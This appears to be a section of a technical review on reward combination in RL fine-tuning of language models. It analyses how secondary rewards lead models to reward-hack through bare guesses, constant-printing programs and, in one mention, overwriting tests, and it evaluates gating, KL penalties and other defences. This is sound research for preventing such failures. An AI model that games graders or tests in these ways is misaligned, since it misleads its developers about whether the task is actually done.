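### Changing the weight during training

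A designer who sees a takeover coming might keep adding the two rewards together but adjust the weight automatically. Li and colleagues tested several ways of managing such a sum. The table shows the share of held-out problems each model answered correctly at the end of training.

| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.8% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
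| Correctness only | 31.0% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Equal weights | 11.9% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Fixed w = 0.1 | 15.5% | 2.7% | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Lagrangian rule | 12.7% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 3.5% |
| Rubric Dropout | 16.6% | 2.8% | 20.3% | 48.8% |
| Equal weights, KL penalty β = 0.01 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Equal weights, KL penalty β = 1 | 7.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

The Lagrangian rule sets a target for the secondary reward and stops paying for it once the model exceeds the target. Li and colleagues adapted it from a 2024 paper by Moskovitz and colleagues on learned reward models. The reward is P + νA, where the multiplier ν starts at 0.5, equivalent to w = 1/3. After each batch, the rule replaces ν with

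max(0, ν + 0.05(0.5 − a))

where a is the share of responses that earned A. The target is therefore 50 percent. If 2 percent of responses are short, ν rises by 0.024 per step, and if all of them are, it falls by 0.025. It reached zero within about twenty steps of the model passing the target, and training continued on correctness alone. All four runs still ended in collapse.

The rule raises the weight while shortcuts are rare, when a low weight would help most, and lowers it too late, only after half the responses earn the bonus. GRPO makes this delay worse because, in groups without a correct answer, the push towards shortcuts stays at full strength until ν is exactly zero.

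The rule worked better where the model could reason within the limit. On the two Llama models with a 128-token brevity bonus, it kept accuracy above 60 percent, compared with about 77 percent when trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer bonus, both Llama models collapsed. The test used only an adaptation of the original method, so it is weak evidence of how well that method works for learned reward models.

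A rule that responded to falling correctness instead would at least track what the designer cares about. It would need to compare the model with one trained on correctness alone, because accuracy can rise above its starting level while the model is learning to guess. Other methods learn the weights during training. Li and colleagues cite one by Lu and colleagues (2026) but do not test it. Any such method faces the same difficulty with GRPO on hard prompts.

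Rubric Dropout removes the secondary reward at random and leaves its weight unchanged. Minglai Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed it for rubrics with several criteria. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, half the groups received a score for correctness alone and the other half received the equal-weight sum. The average reward is therefore 0.75P + 0.25A, the same as with a fixed weight of 0.25, which suggests that dropout works mostly like a lower weight. Its results were within about one percentage point of those at w = 0.1 in all four settings, including the one where both methods prevented the takeover. With three rewards, dropout ended in the same double collapse as the plain sum.

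On a prompt that the model never solves, dropping A from half the groups only halves the number of updates that favour the shortcut, and the remaining updates still reinforce it at full strength. Two rewards are also an unusual case for dropout because they offer far fewer combinations to vary than a rubric with twenty criteria. A model can't easily specialize in a criterion that is often missing, but it could still learn a style that satisfies most of the criteria without doing the task.

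### KL penalties

In all four settings, as in the first brevity example, the KL penalty was too weak at β = 0.01 and too strong at β = 1. For negative answers, the earlier break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the strength at which shortcuts and honest attempts should be equally common. The starting Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 0.7 percent of the time, and at equal weights the collapsed model earned 0.34 more than the correctness-only model, so the estimate is about 0.07. That strength still leaves plenty of room to learn, since training could in principle multiply the odds of a correct response by more than 1,000. A sweep from 0.05 to 0.3 would therefore be a better test of KL penalties than the two published values. The right strength depends on how rare the shortcut is, so a value that works for one bonus may fail for another.

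Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), whom Li and colleagues cite, describe a more basic limit. They argue that a KL penalty does not prevent reward hacking if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but more likely than under an exponential distribution. Suppose that the starting model gives a response with an error of at least one million points once in 10^12 attempts. If training raises the probability of that response to 0.1 percent, the average reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence rises by only about 0.02. The other 99.9 percent of the model's behaviour can stay the same, so the reward can rise enormously without the responses improving. With thinner tails, an error that rare might be only 28 points, and the same change would add just 0.03 to the average reward.

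This argument does not explain the failures in the table, because a reward that is always 0 or 1 has no heavy tail. Raising a response's probability by 0.1 percentage points can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. Those runs failed because β = 0.01 was too small. Heavy tails are a concern for secondary rewards without an upper limit, such as a learned quality score or a measured speed-up. Capping the score avoids that problem, although the model may still learn to earn the capped reward instead of solving the task.

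### Restricting the direction of updates

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the group that made SimHack) try to block the shortcut by limiting which changes training can make to the model's parameters. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which splits the change in a weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by size.

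Researchers compared the direction of largest weight change at step 20 with that at step 80, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In a normal run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with reward hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some individual layers it was below 0.1. The model seems to have started changing in a new direction as it learned the shortcut.

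The method first fine-tunes the model briefly on clean examples and records the K directions in which each weight matrix changes most. During reinforcement learning, it projects every gradient onto those directions and discards the rest of the gradient. It gives more weight to directions with larger changes in the clean phase.

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The true reward in the table comes from an evaluation without the loophole. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and gradient regularization are existing methods that make training smoother without fixing its direction.

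| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The difference after two epochs is large, but it partly reflects when it was measured. Given the batch settings, an epoch is probably about 95 steps, so two epochs end just before step 200. The runs with K = 5 and K = 10 stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. With K = 1, the model had not fully adopted the loophole after 400 steps. The method delays hacking, and a tighter restriction delays it longer, but these runs don't show that it prevents hacking permanently.

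The projection also makes each gradient smaller, and the comparison does not include ordinary training with a lower learning rate, so some of the delay may come from slower learning. The paper describes itself as preliminary, and it tests a single reward with a loophole instead of a weighted sum. For a brevity bonus, the clean examples could be worked solutions, but learning to write shorter solutions and learning to skip them might change the model in similar directions.

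### Can the task come back?

The obvious way to reverse a takeover is to remove the secondary reward and continue training on correctness. The Lagrangian runs nearly test this, because their multiplier fell to zero after the takeover. On Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer bonus, 99.9 percent of answers were still negative at the end. In three other models the habit had begun to weaken slightly, with 90 to 95 percent of answers negative, compared with 99 to 100 percent under equal weights. Their accuracy was no better than under equal weights, allowing for measurement noise of about two points. Li and colleagues do not say how many steps each run spent with the multiplier at zero, so a longer run might have recovered.

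A likely explanation is that the collapsed models no longer produced the responses that training would have needed to reinforce. This is an inference, but the published scores support it. With a correctness reward alone, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In the Lagrangian brevity run on Qwen3-1.7B, 12.7 percent of single responses were correct and 14.0 percent of problems had at least one correct response in four. These figures are so close that the model must have been right every time or wrong every time on nearly all problems. The scores imply that only 2 to 5 percent of its groups of four were mixed, compared with 10 to 14 percent for the starting model, so the collapsed model had less to learn from even though it was more accurate.

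Even the mixed groups may not help. If every response is a bare guess, any correct one is correct by luck, and rewarding it teaches the model to guess that number. If the true answer is negative, rewarding correctness can reinforce the habit the designer wants to remove.

In the three-action model, recovery is possible in principle but can be slow. Li and colleagues prove that, with a reward for correctness alone, honest attempts eventually dominate from any starting point, provided that they have some chance of success and the shortcut does not always earn both rewards. Their formula for incompatible rewards implies that, at ρ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, honest attempts take about 400 updates to rise from 1 percent to half of all responses, and almost 4,000 from 0.1 percent. At ρ = 0.1, both times are five times as long. Recovery follows the same one-over-frequency rule as a takeover,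 but it is slower because an honest attempt earns its reward only some of the time.

Some language models have recovered without any change to the reward. Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses shrank to 9 tokens under the brevity bonus and later grew longer again, and the models that Liu and colleagues trained with a 4,000-token limit regained some of the accuracy they lost early on. In both cases the model was good at the task and the token limit was high enough for real solutions, so real attempts probably never became very rare and still earned high reward.

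Before trying to rescue a run, a designer can therefore sample a few thousand responses and count those that make a real attempt at the task. If one in a hundred does, removing the bonus may be enough. If none does, the model is much like one that could never do the task, a case for which Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Correct solutions saved from earlier in the same run could serve as the training examples.

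Going back to a checkpoint from before the takeover is usually simpler. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy may not be the best one, because shortcuts can already be spreading while accuracy is still rising. If 2 percent of responses are shortcuts at one checkpoint and 0.2 percent at an earlier one, the one-over-frequency rule predicts that the next takeover will come ten times sooner from the later checkpoint. The reward also has to change before training resumes, or the takeover will happen again.

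## Paying the second reward only when the task is done

A designer can keep a secondary reward but give it only to responses that also earn the primary one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this kind of gating was the only combination of rewards that prevented a collapse in every setting and still let the model learn.

### What the gate does to a group

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). The trusted reward, or anchor, is normally the primary one, and the training reward is

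R = P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ)

The gating weight λ sets how much more a response receives for satisfying both rewards than for only being correct. The main experiments use λ = 1, which gives 0 to a failure or a shortcut, 0.5 to a response that is only correct, and 1 to a response that satisfies both rewards. An equal-weight sum differs only in giving the shortcut 0.5.

The table gives the GRPO advantages under both rules for two groups of eight.

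| Response | Equal-weight sum | Gate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *1 with both rewards, 1 correct only, 3 shortcuts, 3 failures* | | |
| Both rewards | +1.89 | +2.33 |
| Correct only | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Shortcut | +0.38 | −0.54 |
| Failure | −1.13 | −0.54 |
| *0 correct, 3 shortcuts, 5 failures* | | |
| Shortcut | +1.29 | 0 |
| Failure | −0.77 | 0 |

In the second group, lowering w would not reduce the shortcut's +1.29, but under the gate all eight rewards are zero, so the group produces no update.

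In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents trained with a standardized second reward for predictions succeeded on 0.7 percent of tasks, compared with 42.9 percent for the baseline. Adding a filter for groups in which every attempt failed raised the success rate to 40.7 percent. The remaining difference from the baseline is well within the margin of error, so these groups seem to have caused nearly all of the drop.

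### Why honest attempts win in the three-action model

Li and colleagues prove a counterpart to their theorem on equal weights. In the three-action model with P as the anchor, GRPO's average update drives the probability of an honest attempt to 1. This holds for any λ above 0 and any starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability, if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

In the proof, a shortcut and an honest attempt again earn the double reward in the same cases. In the remaining cases, the shortcut gets 0, while the honest attempt gets 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. The honest attempt therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more, so its average advantage is higher under any current policy. Its expected reward is higher by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ), which is positive at every λ, so the gate has no critical weight.

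The gating weight λ affects only the speed of learning. If no response can earn both rewards, every reward is either 0 or 1/(1 + λ), and standardization cancels λ. Otherwise, λ matters only in groups that contain both a response that earns both rewards and one that is merely correct. Suppose six responses earn both rewards, one is correct but too long, and one fails. The long correct response has an advantage of −0.90 at λ = 1 and +0.14 at λ = 0.1, so a large λ can penalize correct responses in some groups. In the model, this slows learning of the honest attempt, but the honest attempt still wins because the shortcut earns less on average.

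With the gate, at ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, honest attempts rise from 45 percent to 99 percent in 395 updates when shortcuts start at 5 percent. Under equal weights, the shortcut reaches 99 percent from the same start after 10,235 updates. Learning with the gate can also be very slow. At ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, honest attempts take 1.2 million updates to rise from 20 percent to 99 percent. The theorem has the same limits as the one on equal weights.

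At ρ = 0, the guarantee no longer holds. An honest attempt succeeds only when it earns both rewards, which the shortcut does equally often, so whichever is more likely at the start takes over. If η is also 0, no response earns any reward and the policy doesn't change. The gate therefore keeps the model from learning the shortcut on a prompt it cannot solve, but the model doesn't learn the task from that prompt either.

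### Results on mathematics and programming

The language-model runs used the same models, data and bonuses as the earlier weight sweep. The table compares gated training at λ = 1 with training on correctness alone. The last column gives the rewarded property first under correctness alone, then under the gate.

| Model and bonus | Pass@4, correctness only | Pass@4, gated | Rewarded property |
|---|---|---|---|
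| 1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.453 | 328 → 220 tokens |
| 4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.581 | 310 → 175 tokens |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 0.481 | 0.494 | 3.6% → 3.3% negative |
| 4B, negative answer | 0.634 | 0.632 | 3.9% → 4.1% negative |
| 1.7B, fast program | 0.325 | 0.355 | 359 → 307 ms |
| 4B, fast program | 0.593 | 0.595 | 486 → 434 ms |
| 1.7B, instant exit | 0.325 | 0.335 | 31.8% → 31.0% exit at once |
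| 4B, instant exit | 0.593 | 0.585 | 25.5% → 27.7% exit at once |

With the brevity bonus, responses became 33 and 44 percent shorter, and pass@4 fell by 0.03 and 0.05, a small loss compared with the collapse under an equal-weight sum. The bonuses for negative answers and instant exits, which a correct response can rarely or never earn, had almost no effect under the gate, which is the desired result for a flaw in the grader.

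In programming, the gated models kept their accuracy and wrote somewhat faster code. In one example, the model replaced a nested loop with running totals, which give the same result in far fewer steps. With only 185 held-out problems, differences of up to three points in pass@4 could easily be due to chance, so the table does not show that the speed bonus improved accuracy.

The gate also worked when Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, whereas training on the plain sum had collapsed. The 1.7B model got 25.5 percent right and the 4B model 45.2 percent, compared with 31.0 and 50.3 percent when only correctness was rewarded. About 60 and 66 percent of responses were short, and negative answers stayed near their usual rate. With the gate, the models therefore learned the useful behavior, brevity, without learning to give more negative answers, although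 the two bonuses had the same role in the reward formula.

Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy more on the Llama models, where a short response had to be under 128 tokens. Accuracy was 65.7 percent on the 3B model and 62.7 percent on the 8B model, compared with 76.6 percent when only correctness was rewarded. On the 8B model, a plain sum of the two rewards had given close to the same accuracy as the gate in the run where the model learned to reason briefly. The gate prevented guessing without reasoning, but 128 tokens were too few for all the necessary reasoning.

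The gate also did not stop models from giving short wrong answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the share of such responses rose from 7.1 percent under correctness alone to 38.6 percent with the gate. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so nothing discourages the model from carrying brevity over to problems it can't solve. Under a plain sum, a rising share of shortcut responses is an early warning of a takeover, but in a gated run the share can rise this far while accuracy stays close to the correctness-only level. A designer monitoring a gated run should therefore also check whether accuracy is stable on problems the model can solve.

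### Demanding both rewards

A designer might prefer a stricter rule that rewards a response only when it earns both P and A. For binary signals, this rule is min(P, A), and TAG approaches it as λ grows. In the limit, a correct response without the secondary property receives no reward.

Using the minimum of the two rewards usually failed. With the brevity bonus, both Qwen models ended up giving 9-token guesses, of which 12.5 and 20.5 percent were correct. With the negative-answer bonus, a response can earn a reward only by giving a negative answer, and only on the roughly 5 percent of problems whose correct answer is negative. Every response to the other problems gets zero, so training does not discourage negative answers there. The 4B model gave negative answers 76 percent of the time and was right 3.7 percent of the time. The 1.7B model did not develop this habit but reached only 21.5 percent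 accuracy. Llama's accuracy stayed between 55 and 62 percent with the brevity bonus but collapsed with the negative-answer bonus.

The measured rates from the brevity runs help explain why the minimum failed where TAG did not. They also show a gap in the theorem, which assumes that guesses and attempts earn both rewards equally often. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on correctness alone, 4.3 percent of its responses were correct and short, and 26.7 percent were correct and long. Under TAG, its responses would average a reward of 0.043 + 0.267/(1 + λ), while the guessing model earns 0.119 at any λ. At λ = 1, working through the problem earns 0.177, more than guessing does. Above a λ of about 2.5, guessing earns more.

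The choice of λ mattered less in the actual runs than this comparison suggests. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the same model, and accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent. At λ = 4, the model learned to reason briefly, which earned it a reward of 0.183, more than it would get by guessing. Brief reasoning would also earn more than guessing under the minimum, but the model trained with the minimum never learned it. The starting model was both correct and short only 0.6 percent of the time, and the minimum gave no reward for long correct solutions that the model could later have shortened. With λ at 1 or less, a long correct solution earns at least half the full reward.

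Another candidate is the log-sigmoid rule that Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for learned reward scores. It passes each score through a function that flattens out at high values, so that a very high score on one reward can't make up for a low score on the other. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the reward is

log σ(4(P − 0.5)) + log σ(4(A − 0.5))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When P and A are either 0 or 1, each term is −2.13 or −0.13. Earning neither reward therefore pays −4.25, earning one pays −2.25 and earning both pays −0.25. The steps are equal, which is why this rule could serve earlier as a repeat of the plain sum. Its flattening can help only with graded scores.

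### Length bonuses for correct answers

Many published recipes use some form of gate. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common design and cites six examples from 2025 and 2026, including the report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, and the GDPO paper by Liu and colleagues. The gate can depend on a graded score instead of a yes-or-no check of correctness. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a model to send questions to other models, activates its auxiliary rewards once an answer's overlap with the reference passes a threshold.

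Leng and colleagues tested gated bonuses when training one model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. Each task had a length reward that stayed at its full value up to a reference length for the prompt and fell to zero at twice that length. In mathematics, a wrong answer received no length reward. With GDPO and equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.2 percent when trained without any gated bonuses. The model started at 32.2 percent, so it still improved with the bonuses, but only slightly more than half as much as it did without them.

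One reason is that the weight cancels out again, this time on easy prompts. If all eight responses are correct, the primary reward can't separate them, and the length bonus alone determines the advantages. Leng and colleagues give the example of seven responses with the same length score and an eighth whose score is 0.01 lower. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.47, while a wrong answer in an evenly split group gets −1.87, so training pushes the model harder away from a slightly long correct answer than from a wrong one. In late training, about 16 percent of the mathematics groups consisted entirely of correct answers. TAG has the same property. If all eight responses are correct and four are short, the short ones get +1 and the others −1 at every λ. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) also notes this cancellation for a gated bonus worth at most 0.05.

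Amplification does not fully explain the loss. When Leng and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, mathematics scores were still more than six points lower than in the run without bonuses. Halving the weight of the bonuses recovered far less of the loss than removing them did. Favouring short correct answers probably lowered accuracy in itself, since the harder benchmark problems need long solutions.

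The paper's own method, CONCUR, gives all fully correct answers in a group the same bonus score. It keeps the contrast between correct and wrong answers but drops the ranking by length among the correct ones. This raised the mathematics average to 48.8 percent, almost the level without bonuses. But correct answers scored lower on length than under GDPO, as expected when nothing favours the shorter of two correct answers. A designer who wants short solutions has to rank correct answers by length and accept some loss of accuracy. The gate limits that loss by withholding the bonus from wrong guesses, but doesn't eliminate it.

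A gate also protects less well when the primary reward gives partial credit. Under TAG with λ = 1, a program that passes 60 percent of its tests and earns the speed bonus gets a reward of 0.6, while a program that passes every test but misses the bonus gets 0.5. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the second reward to 0.91 and restores the right order. CONCUR handles this by adjusting the bonus scores so that no response with a lower primary score gets a higher bonus score. On writing tasks, where partial credit is common, this adjustment alone raised benchmark scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on all three models tested.

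### Choosing which reward to trust

All these rules need a designer to say which reward comes first. The order is obvious for correctness and brevity, but it may not be for a set of learned scores. Li and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't require knowing what the rewards mean.

They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps with a batch size of 32. They then have each copy answer 256 held-out prompts and measure how far it has moved from the starting model. The reward that moved the model least becomes the anchor. They discard the test models and start the real run from the original model. Judging by batch size and steps, each test uses about 7.5 percent as much compute as a full run.

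The measure is the reverse KL divergence per token, calculated on the trained model's text. An exploitable reward should drive the model into behaviour it almost never showed before, while learning the task should mostly make existing behaviour more frequent. The table shows how many times as far the secondary reward moved the model as the correctness reward did. The last column uses the forward KL divergence, calculated on the starting model's text.

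| Model and secondary reward | Reverse KL ratio | Forward KL ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.7B, fast program | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B, instant exit | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| 4B, brevity | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4B, negative answer | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4B, fast program | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| 4B, instant exit | 20.6 | 13.2 |

Reverse KL identified correctness in all eight cases. Forward KL would have indicated brevity on the 4B model and could not separate the two rewards on the 1.7B model. Forward KL misses new behaviour because the starting model's text hardly ever contains any.

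Dividing divergence by response length can change which reward looks safer. On Qwen3-1.7B, the brevity reward produced a divergence of 3.47 per token and correctness 0.29. If the brevity model's responses had 9 tokens and the correctness model's had 300, the totals per response would be about 31 and 87, and a comparison of whole responses would have picked brevity. Dividing by length could also make a bonus for long answers look safer than correctness, because the longer answers would spread the divergence over more tokens. Li and colleagues did not test this.

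### Cases where the test would choose wrongly

The test measures how unusual a reward's highest-scoring behaviour is, which is only a proxy for whether the reward is trustworthy. In the three-action model, a policy that always takes one action has a reverse divergence of −ln of that action's starting probability. Suppose the starting model gives negative answers 30 percent of the time and correct ones 5 percent of the time. The divergences are then 1.2 and 3.0, and the test selects the reward for negative answers. With that reward as the anchor and λ = 1, a wrong negative answer earns 0.5 and a correct positive one earns nothing. The gate now works against the task, and the policy learns the shortcut from any starting point.

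The instant-exit bonus came close to this case. Most of the starting 1.7B model's programs already exited at once, and far fewer were correct, so the three-action model predicts the wrong choice. The real test still favoured correctness by a factor of 16. A likely reason is that the early exits were mostly ordinary programs that crashed, while training produced programs that print a constant, which the starting model rarely wrote. The test could still give the wrong result for a shortcut that is already common in exactly the form the reward favours.

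A flawed primary grader causes a different error. Li and colleagues assume that at least one reward has no rare shortcut. If the model can earn the correctness reward by overwriting the tests, training on that reward alone may also produce unusual behaviour and a large divergence. A harmless formatting reward would then look more trustworthy than the correctness reward. If every reward has a loophole, the test still picks one, because it only ranks them. Reading some responses from each test run would reveal such cases. When the designer already knows which signal defines the task, the test is best used to check the grader.

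### What gating costs

The gate removes the learning signal that many designers add a second term to provide. At ρ = 0.02, 85 percent of groups of eight contain no correct response if every response is an honest attempt, and none of these groups produces an update under TAG. On the hard problems that Llama-3.2-3B could rarely solve at the start, gated training with the brevity bonus reached 17.9 percent, less than one point above the plain-sum model that had learned to guess. When a model rarely succeeds, the designer first has to raise its success rate, for example with supervised fine-tuning or easier problems. The designer can also give partial credit for real progress, but this credit has to be part of the primary reward and needs as much scrutiny as the final check.

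TAG also allows only one anchor. A medical assistant might need to be both accurate and safe, with neither goal secondary to the other. If safety were rewarded only when the answer was accurate, then at λ = 1 an accurate but unsafe answer would earn half the full reward, while a safe but inaccurate one would earn nothing. Making the anchor "accurate and safe" avoids ranking one goal above the other, but it has the same weakness as the minimum, because the model earns nothing until it achieves both. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary goals to future work.

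With the gate, both rewards depend on the primary grader. A wrong answer that the grader accepts earns as much as a right one, and if it is also short, it earns the full reward of 1. A plain sum has this problem too, but a designer who adds a gate to prevent exploitation may check the grader less carefully.

So far, only Li and colleagues have published results for TAG, using synthetic bonuses and an unstated number of seeds. Independent evidence for gating in general is broader but mixed. The entity reward in LongTraceRL worked better when only correct answers could receive it, and Verma reports that scaling behavioural rewards by correctness stopped a search agent's reward hacking. But Leng and colleagues found a substantial loss in mathematics with a gate. A designer who adopts a gate therefore still needs a comparison run that rewards only correctness, to measure how much the bonus lowers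 accuracy.
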